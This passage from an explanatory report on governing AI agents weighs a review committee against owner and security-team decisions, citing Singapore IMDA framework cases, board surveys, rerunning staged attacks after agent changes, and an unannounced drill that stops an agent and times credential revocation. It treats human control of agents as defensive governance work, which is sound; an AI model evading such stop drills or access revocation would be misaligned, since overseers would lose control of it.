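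The committee should see each exception's age and number of renewals. An exception renewed four times is effectively a rule change, and members should debate it as one.

### Whether to leave decisions to owners and security teams

Many organisations would rather not set up another committee. An agent's owner knows the work, the security team can already revoke the agent's access, and together they could settle most questions quickly. ASD's ACSC and its partners give this view some support by advising organisations to handle AI security within existing frameworks instead of as a separate discipline.

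PwC Singapore, another case in IMDA's framework, divides responsibility for a report-drafting system among four parties. The owner is accountable for its use, a technology risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain it, and specialists approve the output. This seems sensible when a person reviews every draft, but it would work less well for the support agent, which sends most of its emails unreviewed.

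An owner and a security team also face different incentives. Duarte gets the savings from automatic refunds, while the SOC takes the blame for a breach and gets no credit for short queues. Both can be reasonable and still disagree, so someone has to decide. Some disputes also involve two owners, neither of whom can resolve the conflict alone. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold.

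If a company has a few agents and people always check their work, an owner and a security lead are probably enough, as long as they write down who decides when they disagree. Once an agent can pay money or send out personal data by itself, someone outside the department that benefits from it should have a vote.

Slowness is a fair criticism of a committee like this. With monthly meetings, a request waits about two weeks on average before anyone discusses it, and staff who can't wait may install an agent without asking. According to IMDA, MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, varies its review by how autonomous the agent is: agents with little autonomy take a lightweight route, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and the most autonomous must be escalated to an architecture review. The shop could let Duarte and the SOC lead approve agents that can't change anything or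 send data out, and show the committee a list afterwards.

Changes to existing agents also need a quick review process. IMDA suggests lighter review for small changes to an agent's instructions and full review for a new model or more autonomy. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since one new sentence can alter how an agent treats every ticket. A safer rule would be to rerun the staged attacks after every change and send the change to the committee only if an attack succeeds or the change adds a permission.

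A cautious rollout can keep developers waiting for features. GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, gave its developers two coding agents in October 2025 but didn't let the agents connect to MCP servers. It was only beginning to add those connections when IMDA published the case in mid-2026. In the meantime, developers had useful tools, and GovTech built central logging and tested its controls. Neither this account nor MSD's has figures on incidents avoided or work delayed, so readers can't tell from them whether the delay was worthwhile.

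Survey evidence is thin as well, and mostly concerns company boards:

- The number of S&P 500 companies that disclosed a board committee with responsibility for AI more than tripled in 2025, according to an EY count in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Boards Increasingly Tout AI Expertise* (2025).
- Only about a quarter of directors discuss AI at every meeting, as Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reports.
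- In Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits*, 11% of 950 business leaders described boards with strong oversight, which the firm defined as taking part in AI briefings, setting expectations for policy and including AI in regular board work.
- ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) also found gaps in incident response and training.

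Most of these organisations sell advice or training on governance. Their figures suggest that companies are assigning responsibility for AI faster than they are exercising it, but the figures can't show whether a committee makes agents safer.

Schellman's *New Report* (2026) gives some support to the criticism that governance can be ceremonial. Of more than 500 US business leaders, 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, while 27% called their governance programme fully mature. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schellman sells such audits and an organisation can pass one without a mature programme.

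The shop can test its own committee more directly. The minutes should show that members refused or cut down some requests, as they did with the refunds. Once a year, the chair can also order a real agent stopped on a quiet morning, without warning the engineers, and time how long its credentials keep working. If Duarte can persuade the engineer not to stop the agent, the committee doesn't yet have authority over it.
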